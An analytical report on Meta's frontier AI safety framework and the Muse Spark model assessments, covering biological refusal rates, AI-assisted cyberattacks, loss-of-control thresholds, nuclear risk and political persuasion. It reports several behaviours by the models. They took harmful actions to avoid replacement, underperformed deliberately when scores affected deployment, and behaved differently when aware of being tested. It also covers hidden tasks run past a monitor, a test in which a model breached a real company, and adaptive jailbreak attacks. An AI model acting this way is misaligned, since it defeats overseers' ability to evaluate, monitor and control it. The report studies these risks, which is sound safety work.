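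For biology, the number concerns safeguards rather than ability. In Meta's example, a protected model should refuse or safely answer at least 80% of the requests in BioTIER, a set of 501 prompts about dangerous biology, and at least 40% under each of a set of typical attacks meant to bypass its refusals.

These minimums are low. At the 40% minimum, a disguised request would succeed 60% of the time. If attempts were independent, someone who made five would have a 99% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.4^5). Real attempts are not independent, since a model that refuses a request once will often refuse it again, and Meta also looks for persistent misuse. Even so, passing this test does not by itself make a product safe.

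Muse Spark did far better than the minimum. Meta's product refused 98.0% of the plain requests and at least 92.6% under each of five attacks. However, those attacks used fixed templates. In a separate test covering many kinds of disallowed content, an automated attacker that adapted over several turns succeeded against the underlying model 44.6% of the time. On the version of that test in the July report, attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time against Muse Spark 1.1, compared with 25.2% against the earlier model.

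A refusal rate also does not show whether the answers a model does give would help anyone make a weapon. The Framework has no equivalent number for the biological ability that makes a model high risk, so experts must still judge whether a model has it.

### Attacks and scams outside the laboratory

For cyber risk, there is now evidence of misuse as well as capability. On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Organisations in several sectors had reported incidents. Attackers were combining automated hacking software, originally made for testing defences, with cheap open models or access bought from illegal resellers. This made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent.

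The NCSC also said that none of the weaknesses were new, and that the tools gave attackers no abilities that a typical attacker didn't already have. This fits part of Meta's 2025 reasoning well, because its cyber scenarios concerned attacks that AI made quicker or cheaper. It fits less well with the idea of AI finding unknown flaws before anyone can fix them.

Three weeks earlier, the agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, had warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents. Martin (2026), in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reported that experts had not yet seen an increase in exploited flaws to match the large number that companies were discovering. The two statements are compatible if attackers were mostly using AI against old weaknesses. Defenders were benefiting too. Horne said the Linux kernel project alone had fixed more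 than a thousand flaws in a month.

AI capability was still outpacing recorded misuse. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reported that on 1 December the NCSC told organisations to reassess their risk after two AI models solved the hardest hacking test built by the UK's AI Security Institute.

The evidence on scams is much thinner. In Meta's main test, developed by Charlemagne Labs, a model tries to persuade a sceptical simulated victim to do something unwise, such as clicking a link. Another model scores the conversation out of 100 for believability, consistency and how long the deception remains plausible. Muse Spark scored 57.3 in April, compared with 41.2 to 54.0 for four open-weight models. Muse Spark 1.1 scored 5.1 in July, but Meta gave no new score for the older model, so it is unclear whether the difference reflects the models or how Meta ran the test.

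Even a consistent score would be weak evidence about large-scale fraud. Charlemagne Labs' analysis found that AI could help scammers most with tasks other than persuasion, such as hacking and researching targets, and Meta acknowledged that persuasion was not the most direct limit on scammers' operations. A simulated conversation also cannot measure how many people lose money or how much AI adds to their losses. These results do not establish that scams belonged among the most urgent catastrophic risks.

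### How far the evidence reaches

This evidence does not show that AI has already caused the catastrophes on Meta's list. The NCSC described more attacks by familiar methods, which fall far short of the large-scale casualties or financial loss that Meta's 2026 cyber outcomes require. The agency's warning in *Cyber chief* of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years was a forecast. But waiting for such an attack would defeat the framework's purpose, and rising capability together with rising misuse is about as strong a warning as a company could expect beforehand. Meta was right to prioritize cyber risk before its own tests could show why it should.

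The case for prioritizing chemical and biological risk depends more on severity. Meta supports it with test scores and specialists' opinions rather than records of attackers using AI. That is a reasonable basis for precaution, since even one successful attack could be disastrous and could come without smaller incidents as a warning. But this evidence leaves more doubt about how soon the danger will arrive. Trials comparing amateurs with and without a current model on harmless laboratory work of similar difficulty would reduce that doubt more than another set of exam questions.

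## Whether autonomy and AI research automation could have been included

In 2025 Meta mentioned deceptive AI and AI research automation in neighbouring passages about testing, but treated neither as an outcome to prevent.

Deception matters here because it can make a model's test score too low. If a model recognises a chemistry exam as a safety test and deliberately answers badly, Meta may release a model that it should have held back. Research automation can also make a score out of date, since a model that can write better software for itself, or help to train its successor, may soon be better at hacking than its last test suggested. In both passages, the disaster to prevent is still a cyberattack or a chemical or biological weapon.

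Handling the two risks this way is defensible, because if a model helped Meta build a stronger successor, Meta would test the successor too. The 2025 Framework also covered only harm that followed directly from developing or releasing a model. Research automation causes harm indirectly, by helping to build another model that does the damage.

But the argument holds only if testing keeps up. The cyber and biological thresholds will work less well if successor models arrive faster than Meta can test them, or if models learn to fool the tests. Meta did not say in 2025 what it would do if it found either problem.

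### A reconstruction using Meta's criteria

Meta never published an assessment of either risk against its four criteria, so the table below is a reconstruction. The answers depend on how one words the outcome, since the criteria apply to outcomes and research automation is a capability. The table uses two outcomes: AI systems do so much of the research that AI progress speeds up sharply, and people permanently lose control of a powerful AI system.

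| Criterion | AI research automation | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Partly. Testers can give a model research tasks, but the route from faster research to a catastrophe is harder to simulate | Arguable in early 2025. Testers could simulate single steps, but experts disagreed about the rest of the route |
| Catastrophic | No. Faster research is not itself a harm | Yes, if the system has enough power in the real world |
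| Net new | Yes | Yes |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Probably not. Progress would speed up over months, and a company could stop | Yes, by definition, because people cannot feasibly regain control |

Research automation fails most clearly on the second criterion. To include it, Meta would have had to name the catastrophe it could lead to. If that catastrophe is a new biological weapon, Meta's list already covers it. If it is loss of control, research automation is one way to reach it and does not need its own domain. Starting from outcomes therefore tends to place research automation under other domains, which may explain the omission better than any belief that the risk was small. The criteria did not force that result, however, since OpenAI used nearly the same ones two months later and kept AI self-improvement as one of its three categories.

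Loss of control clearly falls short on at most one of Meta's requirements, that testers be able to simulate the risk. Meta asked only for one or more scenarios that testers could simulate somewhere along the pathway, so a test of whether a model would switch off a monitoring program in a sealed computer environment might have been enough. Meta's threat scenarios also all assumed a human attacker, which was probably a bigger obstacle.

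### What counted as an outcome in 2026

The 2026 Framework kept the four criteria, changing only the baseline for "net new". It made a larger change to what Meta accepted as an outcome. For loss of control, Meta listed two failures: losing the ability to evaluate a model's safety before deployment, and to monitor its behaviour during operation. The scenarios under them cover AI development that outpaces a company's tests, models that behave differently in tests and in use, and models that disable or evade monitoring.

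The first outcome consists of the two problems Meta had mentioned in 2025. Research automation could make development outpace testing, and deception could make test results misleading. Meta later moved both from its notes on good testing to its list of things to prevent.

Meta needed an argument connecting a failed test or monitor to a catastrophe, since such a failure is not itself a catastrophe. The argument, which is split between the main text and a footnote, is roughly as follows.

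1. Many routes to loss of control pass through the failure of the same few control mechanisms.
2. Nobody can list all the catastrophes that might follow, or say when they would happen.
3. It is unrealistic to expect an AI system that people no longer control to perform as intended forever.
4. Catastrophic harm would therefore eventually follow.

Meta calls the last step an assumption. It is also the easiest step to dispute, because a system can go wrong without doing much damage. A scheduling program that nobody could switch off, for example, would be a nuisance. Meta partly addresses this by limiting its definition of loss of control to systems with "potential for significant real-world impact".

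A second gap is that Meta's definition of loss of control requires that people cannot feasibly regain control, but its two outcomes do not. A company that can no longer test a model can decline to deploy it, and engineers can repair a broken monitor. Catastrophe follows only if the company carries on regardless or notices the failure too late.

On a strict reading, the new outcomes do not meet the criteria. Testers can simulate them and they are net new, but they are not devastating in themselves. Harm that arrives "eventually" is not immediate, and the failures may be fixable. Meta could answer that the later catastrophe is part of the outcome, but the outcomes would then fall short on the first criterion, because Meta chose not to trace how a control failure would lead to any particular disaster.

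Meta therefore relaxed the criteria in practice while keeping most of their wording. It had a precedent in its own 2025 list, which counted the spread of a chemical weapon to amateurs as a catastrophic outcome in itself, even though nobody dies until one of them uses it. However, the step from failed oversight to catastrophe is longer and more disputed than the well-understood step from a weapon to deaths.

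The relaxation seems reasonable because a company can protect its ability to test and monitor models without predicting what an uncontrolled one would do, just as a building code can require working smoke alarms without predicting how a fire will start.

### Could Meta have done this in 2025?

Meta could have included a threshold for research automation in February 2025, since OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all had one at the time. Meta could also have tested for it without serious difficulty, because the main coding benchmark in its 2026 assessment comes from a 2024 paper. Models were still poor researchers, but that did not rule out a threshold, because Meta said the outcomes in its framework did not reflect what its models could already do.

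The case is weaker for models that deceive or evade oversight. In 2026 Meta relied on tests of honesty, covert behaviour and self-preservation from papers published in 2025, so for the 2025 framework it would have had to design its own tests or use cruder ones. Meta still described threat modelling for loss of control as "nascent" in 2026. It set no thresholds for two other failures, saying they needed more research. One is people depending on AI so heavily that they can no longer supervise it effectively. The other is an AI system escaping the boundaries a company has set, for instance by copying itself elsewhere.

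A threshold written in early 2025 would also probably have needed several rewrites, since Meta changed its research tests considerably between April and July 2026. Meta had based its framework on outcomes partly to avoid such rewrites, but it could have kept the outcome fixed and updated only the tests, as it now does. The technical obstacles therefore explain only part of the delay until 2026, and legal or strategic pressures may help to explain the rest.

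### The tests for research automation

Meta tests for research automation in two stages. The first is a checkpoint that a model reaches if it can "autonomously and consistently" complete software engineering tasks that would take an experienced professional two hours or more. If a model reaches none of the loss-of-control checkpoints, it gets a rating of moderate or lower; otherwise, it goes on to harder tests.

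In the second stage, Meta looks at whether the model can complete research tasks typical of a senior research engineer who improves AI capabilities at Meta. It also looks for signs that AI progress is speeding up substantially. If the results suggest that the model could contribute substantially to a threat scenario, Meta does more threat modelling and prepares a *safety case* (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough). It then decides whether the risk is high or critical.

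The sign of faster progress depends on how quickly models *saturate* new benchmarks, meaning that they score too well for the benchmark to distinguish between strong models. Meta is looking for fields in which at least two of the latest benchmarks are each saturated within six months of publication, all within an 18-month period. Mathematics would show this pattern if researchers published one benchmark in January and another in September, and a model saturated each within six months. Meta would also need to see the pattern in several other areas, such as scientific knowledge and tasks that AI agents carry out.

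This indicator would give a late warning, because two benchmarks in each field have to appear and be beaten first, and by then the acceleration may be well under way. It also cannot identify the cause, since bigger computing budgets or easier benchmarks could produce the same pattern. It is better suited to catching something that the direct tests have missed. The senior-engineer test is closer to the danger, but Meta published no pass mark for it, so outsiders cannot tell how much of an engineer's work a model would have to do.

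The two-hour checkpoint has a different weakness. It was already low when Meta published it. METR, an organisation that measures AI models' ability to complete long tasks, estimates each model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. In August 2025, eight months before Meta published the checkpoint, METR estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes.

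METR's time horizon is the length of task a model completes half the time, whereas Meta's checkpoint requires consistent success, so GPT-5 would not necessarily have reached it. But models usually do better on shorter tasks, so a model with a time horizon much longer than two hours should be fairly reliable on two-hour tasks.

A low checkpoint does no harm as a trigger for further testing. But once all the leading models pass it, it no longer distinguishes between them, which leaves only the senior-engineer test to do so. In February 2025, a two-hour checkpoint would have been slightly beyond the best models' abilities, and an early warning is most useful at that level.

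### How the Muse Spark models scored

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* and the July report on Muse Spark 1.1 both rated loss-of-control risk as moderate or lower. The table gives the main results. Meta used the reference points to inform its judgement, not as automatic limits.

| Test | What it measures | Meta's reference point | Muse Spark, April | Muse Spark 1.1, July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
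| SWE-Bench Verified, hard subset | Solving real software problems that would take a person more than an hour | About 50% | 42.9% | 24 of 42 solved at least once (57%) |
| MLE-Bench, 30 tasks | Winning a medal in past machine learning competitions | 60% | 15.8% | Not part of the assessment |
| AIRS-Bench | Carrying out research projects from recent papers, where 100 equals the best published human result | None given | 64.8 | 77.0 |
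| MASK | Staying honest under pressure | At least 40% | 89.1% | 95.7% |
| Agentic Misalignment | Taking harmful actions to reach a goal or avoid replacement | At most 50% | 47.7% | 1.1% |

In April, Muse Spark was clearly not an automated researcher. It had up to 24 hours for each MLE-Bench task but stopped after about four hours on average. On AIRS-Bench, it beat the best published human result in 5 of 20 tasks, and in two of those it did so in fewer than half of its attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 won medals in 52% of its MLE-Bench attempts, close to Meta's 60% mark, although Meta found signs that Claude had remembered some of the winning solutions.

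Muse Spark 1.1 narrowly passed the coding reference point in July. A task counted as solved after a single success, although the checkpoint requires consistency. This lenient scoring errs on the side of caution, because passing only leads to more tests. Meta ran those tests and concluded that the model could not reliably do research work over a sustained period. It beat expert results on 7 of the 20 AIRS-Bench tasks, but not consistently across the full set.

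Meta also noted that Muse Spark 1.1 trailed GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or both on newer coding tests. This is weaker evidence because, if the leading models were close to automating research, a model slightly behind them would be close too.

### Self-preservation and awareness of tests

The Agentic Misalignment test puts a model in charge of a task and gives it a reason to do harm, such as a threat to replace it. Muse Spark took harmful actions 47.7% of the time, just under the 50% limit. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 51.4%.

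A limit of 50% is hard to defend as a safety standard when two rival models took no harmful actions. Meta called it an illustrative threshold that it might revise, and applied it only to models that reached certain capability checkpoints. Meta also noted that Muse Spark could not act as an agent in its product at the time, so the test concerned later uses.

Meta published the limit on 7 April and announced the results of Muse Spark's safety testing the next day, so it may already have known the score when it set the limit. However, there is no evidence that the score influenced the limit.

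By July the rate had fallen to 1.1%. The rate mattered more by then because outside developers could use the model as an agent. Some of the improvement may be an effect of the test, however. In about 79% of runs, Muse Spark 1.1's output mentioned that it might be in a test, and Meta found that the model behaved significantly differently in those runs. Meta wrote that the model took harmful actions only about 4% of the time "even when aware". This is hard to reconcile with an overall rate of 1.1%, since 4% of 79% is more than 3%. The numbers would fit if the 4% described runs in which the output did not mention a test. In that case, awareness of the test lowered the rate, but even the unaware rate was far below April's.

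Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, had raised the same problem in April. It found that the first Muse Spark had the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had observed, meaning that the model often wrote in its reasoning that it was probably being tested. Apollo warned that this made it difficult to distinguish genuine good behaviour from behaviour put on for the test. It also found that Muse Spark underperformed 32% of the time when told how its score would affect its deployment, even when it had not been given a goal to protect.

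Meta found that awareness of being tested had affected the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations. None of the three concerned dangerous capabilities or was decisive for the launch. On the chemical and biological tests, the model rarely mentioned being tested. When Meta told it that models with too much biological knowledge would be shut down, its scores on those subjects fell by an average of only 3.6 percentage points.

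These results support the chemical and biological rating better than the loss-of-control rating. Meta looked for deliberate underperformance mainly in chemistry and biology, and acknowledged it might occur in other areas. It also wrote that a sophisticated enough model could adjust its answers to make the whole evaluation look credible, and that tests of behaviour alone could not rule this out. Meta was less careful in its public announcement, where it said its evaluations "confirm" that Muse Spark lacked the autonomy needed to pose these risks.

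The best evidence for the low rating is Muse Spark's poor performance on SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete an ordinary task and a hidden one without alerting a monitor. Muse Spark succeeded in 36.2% of attempts with no monitor and 8.8% with one. Meta's reference point for both conditions was 60%.

The success rate with a monitor seems to have risen between the two models, although it was still low. Muse Spark 1.1 scored 6.8% with the July monitor, which could read the model's reasoning. The first model scored below 2% when Meta let the April monitor read its reasoning too. The first model's 8.8% figure is not directly comparable, because that monitor could see only its actions and answers.

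### The August 2026 incident

On 5 August 2026, less than a month after the second of these assessments, Meta disclosed that Muse Spark 1.1 had broken into another organisation's systems during a cybersecurity test. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reported Meta's explanation that an error by its testing partner had given the model unintended internet access. The partner, Irregular, had also tested the first Muse Spark. CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing* counted it as the third such case in recent weeks, after incidents with OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

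A spokesperson called the Meta case the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that had already come to light, according to ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of 'misconfigurations'*. One fault described in Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* was a made-up company name that matched a real web address. In a small fraction of cases, models considered attacking the real site, and one model strayed to a different site with a similar name. The spokesperson's remark suggests that this fault, or a similar one, caused the Meta incident.

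US senator Lisa Blunt Rochester considered these incidents more serious, writing in a letter to Mark Zuckerberg that the models had planned and carried out attacks on live systems "without specific tasking direction" (Blunt Rochester, 2026). She asked Meta for the model's full instructions, a record of its reasoning, and evidence about why it had sought access.

Those records matter because the known facts fit two accounts. The model's task was a capture-the-flag exercise, so it may have attacked a real organisation after mistaking it for the practice target. That would be dangerous, but the model would still have been trying to do what its testers asked. Alternatively, it may have realised that the target was real and attacked anyway, which would be much stronger evidence of a model pursuing a goal regardless of limits.

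Neither account amounts to loss of control as Meta defines it, because nothing in the disclosures suggests that people could no longer shut the model down. The nearest match in the 2026 Framework is the failure of containment, which has no threshold. But it describes an AI system getting past a boundary, whereas Meta and Irregular attributed the internet access to human error.

The incident does show how a model can cause harm while its developer is still testing it, before anyone has misused it. It also exposes a gap in the tests Meta added in 2026. They check whether a model can automate research, mislead its evaluators or evade its monitors, but a model could pass all of them and still mistake a real company for a practice target.

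## Whether nuclear risk and persuasion were rightly left out

In 2025 Meta did not explain why it left out nuclear weapons or persuasion. The 2026 Framework gives a reason for leaving out nuclear weapons but discusses persuasion only as part of scams. The two omissions raise different questions. For nuclear weapons, the question is whether an AI model could help anyone cause an explosion, which nobody doubts would be catastrophic. Researchers have measured how well models persuade people, but whether that persuasion could cause a catastrophe remains in question.

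### The materials argument

Meta argued in 2026 that the main obstacle for people who want a nuclear weapon is getting the materials, not a lack of expert knowledge that a model could provide. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium. States have spent years building plants to produce these materials, and they guard their stocks. A model could teach a small group the physics without helping it obtain either material.

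That is a good argument about small groups, but it understates how hard the knowledge is to acquire. When OpenAI stopped tracking nuclear risk in April 2025, it also cited physical barriers, including fissile material, specialised equipment and ballistics. But it added that building a working weapon takes significant expertise, much of it secret. If so, a group starting from nothing would have to overcome a lack of expertise as well as the physical barriers, and a model might help with the expertise.

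Chemical and biological weapons need materials too, but Meta covers these weapons and treats restricted materials as only one obstacle for testers to weigh. In one of its scenarios, a group procures a dangerous agent, so Meta evidently thinks a model might help with acquisition as well as knowledge.

The difference is one of degree, but it is large. Unlike enriched uranium, a living agent can reproduce, and much of the equipment for handling it has ordinary uses in medicine and industry. Very few buyers have a lawful use for enriched uranium.

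The argument is weaker for states, which Meta says it takes into account. A government that wants its first bomb would probably try to make its own material, and expert advice could save time on that engineering problem. OpenAI's definition of nuclear risk covers this case because it includes significantly speeding up the development of a nuclear threat without detection. Governments may gain little from a model because they can hire engineers, but Meta has not published a test of this.

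Access to materials is also not one of Meta's four criteria. A nuclear explosion would be catastrophic and immediate, and it would be net new for a terrorist group, since none has ever caused one. The remaining criterion requires a scenario in which testers can simulate some part of the route to the catastrophe, and the scarcity of uranium has little bearing on that. The materials argument is a prediction that no model would cross a nuclear threshold. If the prediction is right, including the threshold would do no harm, although testing against it would take resources.

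Secrecy is a better reason for leaving out nuclear risk. OpenAI points out that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, and Meta says methods for evaluating this risk are still too immature to use.

### Radiological devices

Meta discusses radiological and nuclear risk under one heading, but its argument about materials mentions only nuclear risk. A radiological device, such as a "dirty bomb", spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. Hospitals and factories use radioactive sources, so the material is far easier to obtain than weapons-grade uranium. In 1987 scavengers in Goiânia, Brazil, took a radioactive source from an abandoned clinic without knowing what it was. Four people died and about 250 were contaminated.

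The materials argument therefore fails for these devices, but there are two other arguments for leaving them out. They are comparatively simple, so a model may add little to what an attacker can already do. They would also probably kill far fewer people than a nuclear weapon. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission calls the dirty bomb a weapon of mass disruption rather than mass destruction, and OpenAI gives radiological research a lower priority than nuclear research because it expects the harm to be less severe. Evacuating and cleaning a city centre could still be extremely expensive, so whether the outcome counts as catastrophic depends on an economic threshold that Meta has not set.

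### Testing with government help

Since 2024, Anthropic has worked around the secrecy through a partnership with the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's nuclear weapons. The agency's specialists test Anthropic's Claude models for nuclear and radiological risks, then give the company only high-level results and guidance.

Anthropic does not publish those results, so outsiders cannot tell whether the specialists found that Claude would help anyone build a weapon. It has published results for a safeguard that came out of the partnership, a classifier it described in August 2025. This program separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones, such as a student's questions about reactors. The NNSA supplied a list of warning signs that it could share with Anthropic's staff. In preliminary tests on artificial prompts, the classifier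 flagged 94.8% of the requests about nuclear weapons and none of the harmless ones. Real users who disguise their purpose would probably be harder to catch.

The partnership shows that a developer can have its models tested for nuclear risk without holding the secrets itself, though it does not show how large the risk is. It began about a year before Meta published the 2025 Framework, so secrecy did not make such testing impossible for a large American company. Meta conceded in 2026 that assessing some catastrophic risks will require working with government officials.

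There are also ways to address nuclear risk that take less work. OpenAI has no nuclear threshold, but it trains its models to refuse high-risk questions about building weapons and tests whether they do. Google has a single threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, based on how much a model helps people with low to medium resources cause severe harm. Meta could have adopted similar wording and decided later how to test the nuclear part.

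Meta had already used a wider category in its 2024 model card for Llama 3.1, which has a heading for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive materials. But the tests described under that heading concern only chemical and biological weapons.

### What "emerging" status changes

In 2026 Meta listed nuclear and radiological risk as "emerging", its label for outcomes that need more research before it can set a threshold. A model's nuclear abilities therefore cannot raise its risk rating. The preparedness assessment in Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* covers only the three full domains.

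Meta also did less with nuclear risk than with the other emerging risks. For "physical autonomy", which includes AI systems directing swarms of drones, it wrote a sample outcome and threat scenario and suggested starting with a test of whether a model can land a simulated drone on a particular piece of furniture. For nuclear risk, it described no outcome or scenario and promised only to keep consulting experts about "whether and how" to run evaluations.

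Meta's managers might use one clause in the 2026 Framework to hold back a model with alarming nuclear abilities. The clause, in the explanation of the critical level, mentions "novel catastrophic risks" whose likelihood or severity Meta cannot adequately bound. But it is part of a sentence about models that uniquely enable a threat scenario, and Meta has no nuclear scenario.

Leaving nuclear risk without a binding threshold was defensible, at least for small groups, but leaving it unmentioned in 2025 was not.

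A classified study could settle most of the dispute. Cleared specialists would set tasks based on the hardest steps for a small group and for a state programme, including producing or acquiring material, and compare teams that had a current model with its safeguards removed with teams that did not. They could publish only whether the model had removed a bottleneck, which would reveal very little to an attacker. If the model helped with neither the small group's tasks nor the state programme's, Meta's argument would hold. For radiological devices, a credible estimate of the worst plausible damage might be enough, because an outcome short of catastrophe does not belong in the Framework however much a model helps.

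### Persuasion and the four criteria

Meta's criteria are the best guide to why it left out persuasion. They can be applied to a hypothetical outcome in which AI systems in a covert campaign talk privately with millions of voters and change the result of a national election.

The campaign meets the plausibility criterion fairly well. Testers can measure persuasion directly by having a model talk to volunteers, which is easier to arrange than a realistic test of weapon-making. The later steps, from changed opinions to a changed result, are harder to simulate.

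It is much less clear whether the outcome of persuasion would be catastrophic. A manipulated election is a grave harm, but how devastating it is depends on what the winner does. A campaign that set off mass killing would be catastrophic, although the model would be one cause among many.

Propaganda is old, so only its scale or cost could be net new. Meta accepted a change in scale or cost as net new for automated scams, so it would be inconsistent to reject one for propaganda.

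The campaign might also fail the fourth criterion. Opinions usually shift over weeks or months, which gives opponents time to reply and platforms time to remove fake accounts. A court may also order a new vote later. But if the winners dismantled the courts and stopped holding fair elections, the harm could become irremediable.

Persuasion therefore fails to qualify mainly because it is hard to name a catastrophe that it would directly cause. That is a reasonable ground for omitting it, but scams are a form of persuasion too. One ability Meta added to its scam scenario in 2026 is running tens of thousands of realistic accounts across several platforms while evading detection. A covert political campaign would need much the same ability.

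The best reason for treating scams differently is that people agree they are harmful and can count the money lost. Political persuasion is harder to judge because changing someone's mind can be a good thing. In a 2024 experiment published in *Science*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand had 2,190 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they believed with an AI model. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Under a threshold based on persuasive ability alone, that result would count as a danger.

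### Where Meta sends gradual harms

The 2026 Framework leaves harms that may "unfold gradually or be partially remediable" to Meta's other safety and integrity processes. It does not name these harms, but mass manipulation fits the description.

This passage excludes more than the fourth criterion, which rules out only harms that are both slow and fixable. The passage suggests that being slow, or being partly fixable, can be enough. A campaign that gradually and permanently destroys trust in elections passes the criterion, but a reader of the passage might conclude that it belongs elsewhere. The word "partially" adds to the problem, since a remedy that repairs only a third of the damage is still a partial one.

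Meta does not consistently leave out risks that develop gradually. It says that the loss of human oversight, one of its emerging risks, "can be gradual", yet it keeps that risk in the Framework as a subject for research. Gradual development therefore cannot be the whole reason why persuasion is missing from the emerging risks.

Handling slow harms through other processes is sensible if those processes can affect a release. But Meta did not say what level of manipulation would lead it to delay or withhold a model under them. Without that information, outsiders cannot tell whether the other processes handle the risk better or only make it less visible.

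### How persuasive are the models?

The best evidence comes from two papers published in December 2025, ten months after the 2025 Framework and four months before its revision.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran three experiments with 76,977 people in the UK. Participants discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. When the researchers combined the most effective techniques, the models moved opinions by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group. In the experiments with a one-month follow-up, more than a third of the effect remained.

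Training a model specifically to persuade increased its persuasiveness by up to 51%, and changing its instructions increased it by up to 27%. Using a bigger model or tailoring the message to the individual made less difference. The most persuasive models filled their answers with factual claims, and the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues studied real elections in *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, published in *Nature*. Each participant talked to a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates. The table shows how many points, on a 100-point scale, the model moved people who had leaned towards the other candidate.

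| Election | Participants | Shift towards the model's candidate |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 2,306 | 3.9 points for Harris, 1.5 points for Trump |
| Canada, 2025 | 1,530 | About 10 points |
| Poland, 2025 | 2,118 | About 10 points |

The larger American shift was roughly four times the typical effect of the video advertisements that researchers had tested in earlier presidential elections.

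These are large effects for political persuasion, but both studies tested people who had agreed to take part and then paid attention. In a real campaign, most people would ignore the message, and the other side could use AI too. People whose answers shift on a rating scale also may not change their vote.

The number of voters a campaign reaches matters as much as its persuasive skill, but the experiments did not measure reach. As an invented example, suppose a campaign gets 5% of voters to hold such a conversation, and one in 50 of them switches sides because of it. That changes one vote in 1,000. Each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so the margin moves by 0.2 percentage points. This could decide a very close election but not most elections. If half of all voters held such conversations, the margin would move by 2 points.

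Meta could also cite the *Science* paper to justify leaving persuasion out of a framework for frontier models. After training for persuasion, a small version of Meta's own Llama 3.1 was about as persuasive as OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o. If small models can be trained to do this, a threshold that applies only to the most advanced models would miss many of the dangerous ones. Biological risk is different because the concern is mostly about what the most capable models can do.

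### OpenAI removed persuasion and Google added it

OpenAI tracked persuasion in the beta version of its Preparedness Framework but dropped it in April 2025. It said that many of the problems need society-wide solutions and that persuasion did not fit its criteria, without saying which one it failed. Deaths or economic losses large enough to meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm would be hard to attribute to propaganda. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would stop assessing models for this risk before release and would instead restrict political uses and watch for violations afterwards.

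The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI had not even made persuasion a research category, as it had nuclear risk. He also criticised defending only against dangers that a company can describe in detail. Meta's 2026 list likewise has nuclear risk under investigation and omits persuasion. The agreement between the two companies is weak evidence that Meta was right, because OpenAI had partly based its criteria on Meta's.

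Unlike Meta, Google DeepMind added a threshold for "harmful manipulation" to its framework in September 2025 (Flynn, King and Dragan, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, 2025). A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, and severe harm could reasonably result. The company told Axios that it had developed new tests involving human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025).

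Google saw the same difficulties as Meta and OpenAI. The April 2026 version of its framework calls the persuasion threshold exploratory and says the harm would arrive more slowly and society could defend itself. But Google kept the risk on its list and used these points to argue against very costly security for models that reach the threshold. It still recommends the same level of security as for its chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threshold.

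OpenAI later brought manipulation back to meet Californian and European legal requirements. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks, alongside cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It sets out risk tiers for the other three but not for manipulation, which OpenAI thinks is often better handled by monitoring after release. OpenAI (2026) said that its Preparedness Framework remained the foundation for managing the most serious risks, so the change was smaller than it might appear from the new list.

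Google's approach is better for a risk this uncertain. An exploratory threshold commits a company to look for the danger without requiring it to say exactly where the danger begins. But a threshold this vague leaves the company to decide what counts as a high-stakes situation, and under commercial pressure it may decide that no situation qualifies.

### Does owning the platforms make a difference?

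Meta owns some of the platforms where a manipulation campaign would happen, so it has a better case than OpenAI for handling persuasion separately. Meta's *Q2/Q3 2025 Adversarial Threat Report* (2025) notes that the company has published reports on influence operations since 2017. Its investigators can see which accounts work together and remove them, whereas a test before release can only estimate what someone might do with a model.

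However, Meta deals with scams in the same way. Its *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) has a chapter on fraud and scams as well as a study of influence operations that use AI. If the work of Meta's investigators justified leaving persuasion out of the Framework, it would also have justified leaving out scams.

Platform enforcement also covers only part of the problem. Someone could use a Meta model to write messages for another company's network, or for emails and phone calls that Meta never sees. Deciding to remove an account after a campaign has begun is also different from deciding whether to release the model used in it.

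Meta's ownership of its platforms raises a further concern. The main limit on the persuasion experiments was that people had to agree to a conversation, but an assistant built into Facebook, Instagram or WhatsApp already has an audience. If it favoured one side of a political question, whether by design or by an accident of training, it could influence many people without any fake accounts. Meta's work on influence operations targets outsiders who deceive its users, so it is not designed to catch this. Meta's published assessments contain no evidence that its assistant does this, but they do not include persuasion as a preparedness domain.

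On balance, Meta's ownership of social platforms justifies handling existing influence operations separately, but it also strengthens the case for testing how persuasive models are before release. Meta could have listed manipulation as an emerging risk in 2026 with little effort. It had the data to study the problem, and by then it had two large experiments to build on.

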